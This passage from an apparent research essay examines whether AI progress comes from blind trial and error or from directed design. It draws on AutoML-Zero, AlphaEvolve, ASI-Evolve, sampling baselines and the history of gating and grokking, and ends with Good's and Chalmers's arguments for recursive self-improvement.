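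The search rediscovered linear regression and then a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, including the code that calculates the gradient. The best evolved program correctly told apart two kinds of small images about 84 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a two-layer network designed by hand. The evolved program rescaled its gradients and averaged its weights over time, two techniques that people had already invented.

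Selection was essential. For some simple tasks, only about one random program in 10^12 was any good. Evolution's advantage over independent guessing was larger on tasks where good programs were rarer.

*AutoML-Zero* is good evidence that blind changes to code can produce a learning method. However, the main methods it rediscovered were decades old, and the designers supplied a lot. They fixed the three functions and the loop that presents an example, collects a prediction and reveals the answer. Without that loop, the search would also have had to discover learning from examples. The designers chose operations that let a programmer write gradient descent in a few lines, and tasks so small that one processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

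### Random choices among good parts

Designers built far more into their searches for network architectures. In the late 2010s, researchers developed elaborate search methods, some of which used thousands of processor-days per search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar compared leading methods with picking architectures at random from the same set. On a standard image test, their best version of random search had an error rate of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.76 percent for DARTS, which searches by gradient descent. On a language task, random search did slightly better.

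Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, likewise found that the leading methods did about as well on average as a random choice. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020), by Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, helps explain why. In a widely used search space (the set of candidates a search can produce), nearly all the architectures had similar accuracy, and the details of training affected the results more than the architecture did. The designers had left few bad choices in the space by restricting it to a handful of operations already known to work on images, arranged in repeating blocks within a fixed overall plan.

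In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) went further by choosing the connections between parts of a network at random. Their networks averaged 79.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large image recognition test, compared with 77.1 percent for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network of similar size. But the researchers had chosen the random process and used the same proven type of part throughout. They concluded that the design work had moved from individual networks to the procedure that generates them.

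Random search can therefore match elaborate search when almost every candidate in the search space is good. Good programs are much rarer in *AutoML-Zero*'s search space, and random search did far worse there than evolutionary search.

### What changes when a language model writes the candidates

Older evolutionary methods needed hand-written rules for mutating programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular field. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, uses the language model Gemini to revise programs instead. Because the model reads the whole program, it can in one revision add an input to a function and correct every line that uses the function. A blind search would have to make all those edits by chance in the same trial.

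The user supplies an initial program, with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The initial program can be crude, but it must be complete. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with any instructions, equations or papers the user has provided.
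3. A Gemini model writes a set of edits, each consisting of a piece of code to find and the code to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits and tests the new program. It can start with easy tests and save the expensive ones for programs that pass.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one.

A fast Gemini model writes many of the candidates, and a stronger, slower one occasionally suggests better ones. The system typically needs thousands of samples. FunSearch, its predecessor at DeepMind, used smaller models and needed millions, even though it evolved only a single function of up to 20 lines.

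AlphaEvolve's best-known early result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods, through 15 mutations. Several of these mutations added random noise to the numbers the program was adjusting, to help it explore, so the program produced by this directed search relies partly on random changes itself.

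Novikov and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by switching some off. When they gave the model the same initial program every time, instead of its own earlier successes, results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. Using only a small language model also made results worse. The gains in their tests therefore depended on both cumulative selection and the strength of the language model.

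### Gains for Google's own AI training

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel has to split large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile sizes. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Those figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of training time.

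AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a routine used when running language models, by 32 percent in one configuration. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming AI chip, although Novikov and colleagues note that tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

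The 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time is a meta-level improvement, because Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's candidates. It is small, since halving the training time would take about 69 improvements of that size. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes kernel work that used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

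A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects customers' results. The payments company Klarna, for example, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks.

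In all these cases, someone already had a working program and a way to score it. Customers must still provide both, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says the user typically provides the evaluator. Getting the set-up right can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

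### A search that starts from the research literature

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to network architectures, training data and learning algorithms. Its architecture search started with a store of about 150 entries drawn from 100 research papers. In each round, the system retrieved relevant entries and gave them to the language model that wrote the next design. Another component analysed each experiment and recorded lessons for later rounds.

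The system started from DeltaNet, a human-designed network that processes long texts with less computation than the standard design. In 1,773 rounds, it found 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet in medium-sized tests. Xu and colleagues then trained larger versions of five of them, with about 1.3 billion weights each. The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, while Mamba2, a leading human design, beat it by 0.34 points.

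This comparison somewhat favors the system, because most of the gain came on the benchmarks that had guided the search. On six other benchmarks, the same architecture beat DeltaNet by only 0.25 points, although another of the five architectures beat it by 0.66. Mamba2 scored 0.13 points below DeltaNet on those six. Across all the benchmarks, the five architectures beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.56 points, which is still more than Mamba2's gain.

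The other two searches also produced gains. In one, the system wrote rules for cleaning training data, which raised a model's average score on 18 benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.1 percent. In the other, it spent 300 rounds revising GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and found ten variants that did better on a small model. Three of them also did better on a larger model in every subject tested. The best raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam, from 20.0 to 31.7 percent, a gain of three or four questions out of 30.

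All of these searches were meant to be guided. Testing one architecture takes hours of training, and Xu and colleagues write that the system therefore "cannot afford to explore blindly". New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that Xu Weixian, the lead author, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, "We don't pursue 'blind evolution' without human guidance". Xu added that people always propose the experiment's purpose and core ideas.

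Xu and colleagues also traced where the designs came from. Of all the architectures, 51.7 percent derived from the research papers, 38.2 percent from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1 percent from neither. Among the 105 successful ones, the shares were about 49, 45 and 7 percent. From these figures one can work out a rough hit rate for each source:

| Origin of the design | Designs tried | Beat DeltaNet | Hit rate |
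|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 917 | 51 | 5.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 677 | 47 | 6.9% |
| Neither | 179 | 7 | 3.9% |

Seven successes are too few for a firm comparison, but the order is consistent with knowledge raising the hit rate. A language model wrote the designs in the last row, so they weren't blind either.

On a simpler problem, Xu and colleagues removed the store of papers and had the system rely on what they call trial and error. Its results improved slowly at first, then jumped and kept improving. The papers evidently saved time but were not necessary, though the model still had what it had learned in pretraining.

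### Two simple baselines

AlphaEvolve and its successors are code evolution systems, which repeatedly generate, score and revise programs. To find out how much the systems' many parts contribute, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared the systems with two very simple ones in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*.

The first, independent sampling, gives a language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. No program affects the next. The second, sequential sampling, works in generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, each prompt includes three programs from the previous generation and their scores. The system picks these three at random from those that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers. After ten generations it starts over.

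AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so Gideoni and colleagues mainly compared independent and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for using Gemini 2.5 models. In the circle-packing problem, for example, a program must fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. With this budget, ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800 programs, one per generation, while independent sampling produced about 2,000 and sequential sampling about 1,200.

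| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
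| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, ShinkaEvolve did so on three, and independent sampling on two. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

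ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so another run could have given different results. But the comparison doesn't seem deliberately biased against it. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there. They also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults weren't competitive.

The experiment is stronger evidence against elaborate selection than against selection of any kind. Sequential sampling had a better average rank than independent sampling (1.8 versus 2.3), so reading earlier programs evidently helps a model. The model also saw those programs' scores, so it could itself select among them by imitating the better ones.

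All three low-budget searches did much worse than AlphaEvolve on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while none of the three got past 438. Novikov and colleagues found that this was also one of two problems on which AlphaEvolve did worse when it couldn't build on its earlier programs. Simple sampling may be enough when a good program fits in a single answer, but fall behind when the solution takes a long series of improvements. A larger budget could also explain the gap, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

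*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some other evidence that the machinery matters. Its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, on six of nine problems with matching budgets. But that result compares one complicated system with others, so it doesn't show that any of them beats plain sampling.

Prompts make such comparisons difficult. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. It found its best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. *ASI-Evolve* reports a top result on this problem in 17 rounds, and part of that speed may likewise come from the knowledge in its store.

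### Changing the problem instead of the search

All four methods reached exactly the same bound on the uncertainty inequality, which suggests they had found the best answer available to them. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by changing which answers were available.

The problem concerns a function *f* and its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a combination of waves. Let A(*f*) be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. For all functions that meet certain conditions, the product A(*f*) · A(*f̂*) is at least a constant C whose exact value is unknown. Each such function gives an upper bound on C, so the aim is to find one with the smallest product.

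AlphaEvolve's users had taken their formulation from an earlier mathematical paper. It considers only functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π) · x,

where the H's are fixed polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, and the search chooses the coefficients α. The mathematicians had obtained a bound of 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve and the other three methods improved it only to 0.3521.

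Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to prevent numerical errors. The new form still includes every function of the old one, so the best possible bound could only stay the same or improve. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

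The effect also works in reverse. Limiting each circle's radius to 0.1 in the packing problem left all three methods with the same, lower total of 2.514.

None of the systems could have made the change to eight terms, because people had fixed the form of the function in the evaluator beforehand. A program could in principle work out a better formulation and prove it valid, but Gideoni and colleagues note that nobody has observed this. For these problems, the biggest improvement came from a person who understood why the search had stopped.

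### Designing agents and entering competitions

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for scaffolds, the software around a language model. Each candidate was a program that could call a model up to ten times per question. Candidates were selected by their scores on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, repeated three times, and the selected scaffolds were then tested on the 2025 exam. ADAS is another system that designs agents automatically. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including a retest in which each scaffold was run ten times on both exams.

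| Scaffold | 2024, when selected | 2025 | 2024, retested | 2025, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by ADAS | 26.7 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Found by ShinkaEvolve | 34.4 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Found by independent sampling | 35.6 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Majority vote of ten answers | 32.2 | 26.7 | 37.0 | 28.7 |

All three selected designs lost between 11 and 15 points on the new questions. Some of that loss came from the 2025 exam being harder, since the majority vote, which nobody had selected by its score, also lost 5.5 points. The retest on the 2024 questions, which had been used to select the designs, shows how much luck had raised their original scores. The design from independent sampling scored 8.9 points lower on the retest, and ShinkaEvolve's scored 4.7 points lower.

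None of these designs beat the majority vote on the 2025 exam. Better testing helped more than a better search did. When Gideoni and colleagues retested promising candidates before choosing one, independent sampling found a scaffold that scored 29.0 percent on that exam, about level with the vote.

The results were different in machine-learning competitions. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each of ten contests from the website Kaggle. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, in six of them, while independent sampling did so in only three. Programs written in one go almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the contest descriptions didn't mention. Independent guesses are of little use against errors that even a knowledgeable model can't foresee, so both baselines also had the model read the error messages and repair its code.

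### Whether a language model's samples are random search

In Gideoni and colleagues' first baseline, "random sampling", chance decides which program the language model writes, and no score affects the next draw. The search is still directed, because the model has learned from a vast amount of code and mathematics that people wrote, tested and kept. It therefore draws from a distribution already concentrated on sensible programs.

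In *AutoML-Zero*, about one random program in 10^12 worked on some simple tasks. A current language model can write a standard method such as linear regression correctly on request, so its success rate on those tasks is close to 1. That difference corresponds to about 40 bits of built-in knowledge. The comparison is rough because the two generators write in different languages, but the difference is still much larger than those between ShinkaEvolve and the baselines.

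Rediscoveries mean less when a language model makes them, because the answer may have been in its training data. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a laboratory at Old Dominion University that used AlphaEvolve to look for formulas describing death rates in old age. In about 500 evaluations, the system arrived at the Kannisto model, published in the 1990s, "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The prompt may well have left the formula out, but the training data for Gemini, the language model AlphaEvolve uses, very probably included it. *AutoML-Zero*'s mutations, by contrast, did not draw on any knowledge of gradient descent, although its designers knew which operations a learning method would need.

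The search is still partly blind. *ASI-Evolve* drew on a store of research papers and an analysis of every experiment, but only one in 17 of its designs beat the starting point in its medium-sized tests, and the system could not reliably predict which ones would. The model narrows the candidates to plausible ones, and trial and error finds the ones that work, much as it does for a researcher who tries ten sensible variants.

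Sampling from a language model is therefore directed search, though the choice among plausible candidates is blind. Its success can't be credited to random changes. A direct test would replace the model with random edits and keep the evaluator and budget the same. Gideoni and colleagues didn't include a random-edit generator, but *EvoMO-SR* replaced the model with a random operator in a small test on formulas, and the random operator did worse.

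## Accident and trial and error in human AI research

People invented the networks, training methods and tests that all these searches rely on. If they did so largely by trial and error, some of what looks like deliberate design in AI also came from search. Donald Campbell thought all discovery works this way. *Without Miracles* quotes him as calling blind variation and selective retention "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Nobody can know in advance that a truly new idea will work, because that would mean already having the knowledge. People therefore have to produce ideas without that knowledge, test them and keep the ones that succeed.

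Simonton expresses this as a formula for the creativity of an idea:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v),

where *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v*, as before, is the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness. An idea with *p* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.9 scores 0.81 if the person had no idea whether it would work, 0.41 if it was an educated guess (*v* = 0.5), and 0 if the person was certain. Simonton concedes that this can make Campbell's theory look like a tautology, since the formula rewards blindness by definition.

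Experts, however, guess far better than chance. Stein and Lipton remark that if scientists' conjectures were random, it would be a miracle that an astronomer's are usually about things like asteroids. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, traces much of the disagreement to three meanings of "blind". Variation is random if every candidate is equally likely. It is undirected if, as with mutations, a candidate's usefulness doesn't affect whether it appears. It is unjustified if nobody knows beforehand whether the candidate will work.

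Scientists' hypotheses are usually unjustified but seldom undirected, because they tend to occur as possible solutions to a problem. If "blind" means unjustified, Campbell's claim is defensible, but hardly anyone would dispute it, and it implies nothing about how many trials a discovery takes. The number of trials depends on how much the researcher knew when choosing what to try, which varies greatly between discoveries.

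### Activation functions without an explanation

Almost all current language models are Transformers, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Each Transformer layer contains a small feed-forward network, which takes a list of numbers *x* and calculates

max(0, xW₁)W₂.

It multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights W₁, replaces any negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. The middle step is the activation function, in this case ReLU.

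Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried seven alternatives. Two of them, GELU and Swish, replace the sharp corner at zero with a smooth curve. The other five use gating, in which the network calculates two lists and multiplies them entry by entry:

(g(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂.

Each number in the first list controls how much of the matching number in the second gets through. The five versions differ only in the function *g*. Gating needs a third matrix, so Shazeer narrowed the gated layers from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. The table gives each network's error at filling in missing text.

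| Feed-forward layer | Gated | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard) | No | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 |
| GLU | Yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | Yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.633 |

All five gated layers beat all three ungated ones. If gating made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 56. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence".

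Shazeer may not have known why gating would help, but the trials were far from blind. Five of the seven alternatives beat the standard layer, whereas good programs were extremely rare in *AutoML-Zero*'s search space. Shazeer was combining parts that had already worked elsewhere. Other researchers had used gated layers in a different kind of language network in 2016, and had proposed GELU and Swish as replacements for ReLU. Shazeer also had a working program, a standard task and a reliable baseline. Scores from repeated shorter runs typically varied by 0.01 or less, so an improvement of 0.04 stood out.

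This is close to what Simonton calls a lucky guess. Simonton's example is a chemist who finds that a common catalyst works for a new reaction but has no sound knowledge of why. Until someone finds the reason, the success could be a fluke that depends on unusual circumstances.

The benefit of gating held up in later tests. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many published changes to the Transformer, and GEGLU, a form of gating, reduced the error from 1.865 to 1.807. Some other published ideas did worse than the plain Transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search and had an error of 1.890. SwiGLU, another form of gating, has since become a standard part of language models, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for gating's success as poorly understood.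 It looks for an explanation in condition numbers, which measure how unevenly gradient descent makes progress in different directions.

### An experiment that nobody stopped

An accident led to the discovery of "grokking". Researchers at OpenAI were training small Transformers to add numbers modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 97 as hours do after 12. The networks were trained on some of the possible sums and tested on the rest. At first they memorized the training sums but failed on new ones, and researchers normally stop training at that point.

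Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) reports that a member of a team led by Alethea Power went on vacation and forgot to stop a neural network's training run. The network's accuracy on unseen sums later jumped to 100 percent. "And then one day, we got lucky," Power told a conference. "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) similarly reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left experiments running for days instead of hours.

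The accident only gave the network more training time. The team noticed the result because automatic tests on unseen sums were still running. Without those tests, the network would have seemed to be still memorizing. The result surprised the researchers because they knew that networks in this state were not expected to recover. They then repeated it with other tasks and networks, and found that the network had arranged the numbers in a circle.

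Explaining the result took more expertise. Neel Nanda trained an even simpler network and worked out from its weights that it was adding numbers by turning them into sines and cosines. The improvement was less sudden than it looked. The general method had been forming gradually alongside the memorized answers, and regularization, a standard technique that pushes networks towards simpler solutions, helped it replace them.

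Expertise was an obstacle here as well as a help. Researchers didn't try such long training runs because they were sure the runs would fail. Simonton points out that aimless tinkering is almost always useless, but that people who tinker without knowing what should work don't filter out good ideas that look bad. A deliberate test of longer training times would also have found grokking. Grokking improved researchers' understanding of how networks learn, but it didn't make AI more capable, since ordinary programs can already add modulo 97.

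### A method derived from theory

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht wanted to speed up kernel methods, which were once strong rivals to neural networks. A kernel is a formula k(x, y) that scores how similar two data points are. Kernel methods typically compare every pair of training examples, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million examples. Rahimi and Recht's idea was to replace each data point with a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two lists together would give roughly the kernel's score. Much faster methods could then learn from the lists.

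For kernels that depend only on the difference between *x* and *y*, mathematics supplies the numbers. Each one is

√2 · cos(w · x + b),

where *b* is a random angle and *w* comes from a probability distribution that one can calculate from the kernel. If one multiplies the number for *x* by the number for *y* and averages over all random draws, the result is exactly k(x, y). With D draws, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√D.

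The method draws its random features from a distribution that theory specifies in advance. It doesn't test the features and keep the good ones, and nobody found the method by blind search. The theory also limits how large the error can be, but Rahimi and Recht still needed experiments to find out how well the method worked on real data, where it outperformed the leading large-scale kernel methods.

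### The alchemy dispute

In 2017 this paper won a Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading AI conference, and Ali Rahimi used the award talk to charge that machine learning had become a form of alchemy. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) reports his complaint that researchers didn't know why some algorithms worked and others didn't, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. It also quotes François Chollet, then at Google, as saying that people relied on "folklore and magic spells".

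The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also argued that insisting on theory first can do harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, he wrote, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though it worked well in practice. They turned instead to methods with better guarantees, and LeCun pointedly included random features among these. He compared the switch to looking under a street light for keys lost somewhere else. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That’s Not a Bad Thing* reports that LeCun later described deep learning as an engineering science concerned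 with inventing new artifacts.

Rahimi and LeCun agree that researchers were using methods that theory could not yet explain, though they disagree about how worrying that is. LeCun's historical examples are a good reason not to wait for a theory before using something that works. However, neither shows that the inventions came from blind trials. James Watt had no theory of thermodynamics, but he knew that an engine wasted steam by cooling and reheating its cylinder on every stroke, and he added a separate condenser to prevent this. Shazeer likewise had no theory of gating but had good reason to try it.

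### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, goes further and argues that building human knowledge into AI systems usually loses in the long run. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods that depend on human knowledge of a subject. In Sutton's chess example, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. *The Bitter Lesson* names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Sutton concludes that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than build in what people have already discovered.

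The search and learning in Sutton's examples have plenty of direction, so they aren't evidence for undirected search. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, gives about 2.3 trillion sequences. Chess programs use what they have already examined to skip sequences that can't affect the decision, which in the best case leaves about 3 million. They also score the resulting positions, and in 1997 they did so with a formula people had written. Most learning is now done by gradient descent, which is also directed.

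Blind search is also general and can use any amount of computation, but more computation may improve it very little. On the combination lock with a hidden string of bits, a thousand times as much computation lets it open a lock only ten bits longer. Sutton's argument favours methods that need little knowledge of the subject and improve a lot with more computation, which few undirected searches do.

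### Many small trials or a few large ideas

If Sutton is right, the most valuable inventions should be those that make better use of large amounts of computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

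The researchers first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its activation function, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the Transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

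The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues divided the total gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

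On these figures, two large changes account for 88 percent of the progress, and the small ones account for the rest. The factors multiply to roughly 3,360, so the shares are calculated from logarithms.

The largest networks in these experiments had 29 million weights, and reaching the scale of 2023 meant extrapolating the LSTM results to about 100,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic and hesitates to rely so heavily on one paper, though it finds the general explanation plausible. The estimate of 22,000 is also 6.5 times the total, and many small improvements that nobody tested could account for the difference.

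A large idea can also guide many small trials that make it work. A note on contributions in the 2017 Transformer paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace the older recurrent design with attention, which lets the network relate every word to every other. It also credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants". The second large change came from careful measurement. In 2020, researchers published a rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. A later team found that network size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, and others traced the earlier error partly to the small size of the networks in the first study.

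Work on training data looks more like trial and error. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because the Transformer was already in use by 2019. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

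People improve training data largely by filtering it in different ways, training models on the results and keeping the filter that works best. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make many such improvements simply by testing them. The trials are still guided, since some filters use a model trained to predict which text will help. Predictions about which data will help can also be wrong. The Pile, which people carefully assembled from 22 sources, did worse on Patel and Han's tests than an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

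In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, who also attributes most progress to data, notes that reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, became practical for language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Better pretraining had raised their success rate, which matters because a model that solves one problem in a million gets almost nothing to learn from, while one that solves one in ten gets a useful signal after a few attempts.

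### The missing failures

Researchers rarely publish trials that failed, so the record makes their guesses look better than they were. Stein and Lipton illustrate this with a confidence trick described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A con man writes to 1,024 gamblers, telling half that a team will win and half that it will lose. He then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, one gambler has seen ten correct predictions in a row.

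Research can produce the same illusion without any dishonesty. If a hundred groups each try a useless change, and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a gain by luck, about five groups will have something to publish. Stein and Lipton add that scientists may forget the alternatives they considered, or may find a justification only after a lucky guess has succeeded, either of which would make the work look more deliberate than it was. Shazeer could easily have made up a reason for gating's success, and it is hard to tell how many researchers have done that. Accounts of research can also exaggerate the role of chance, because an accident like grokking makes a better story than the planned experiments around it.

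An automated search can avoid much of this problem by recording every trial, as ASI-Evolve did with its architectures. Nobody has a comparable record for human researchers, so their success rate is unknown.

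## What arguments for recursive self-improvement require of undirected steps

Researchers often find improvements without knowing why they work. But arguments for recursive self-improvement are about a long series of improvements, each of which makes later ones easier to find. Luck can produce a single discovery, but it may not be enough to produce such a series.

### Good's argument

The best-known argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

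I. J. Good thought that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. His argument doesn't need this, because an ultraintelligent machine found by trial and error would still, by definition, be a better designer than people are.

A machine found by luck may be unable to design a better one, even if it is better at design than people. As Chalmers reconstructs the argument for recursive self-improvement, a machine that is better at design than people can design something better than anything people could design. If people designed the machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. This doesn't follow if they found it by luck. Suppose the best machine people can design has an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and a lucky search produces one of 130. The lucky machine might be able to design machines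 of up to 115. That is well above what people can design but below its own level, so to get any further it would have to continue the search that produced it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's feedback can run through a whole research operation, made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than a single machine. Blind search could do some of the work while people or models with more understanding do the rest.

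### Where Chalmers's premises need understanding

Chalmers breaks the case for an intelligence explosion into three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead.

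The first premise doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system with more than human intelligence would take complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain without much theory, and that artificial evolution or machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

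The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In the formal version, G(*x*) is a system's level of some ability, such as programming, and G′(*x*) is the highest level of that ability in any system that *x* can create. If *a* has more of the ability than *b*, then

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

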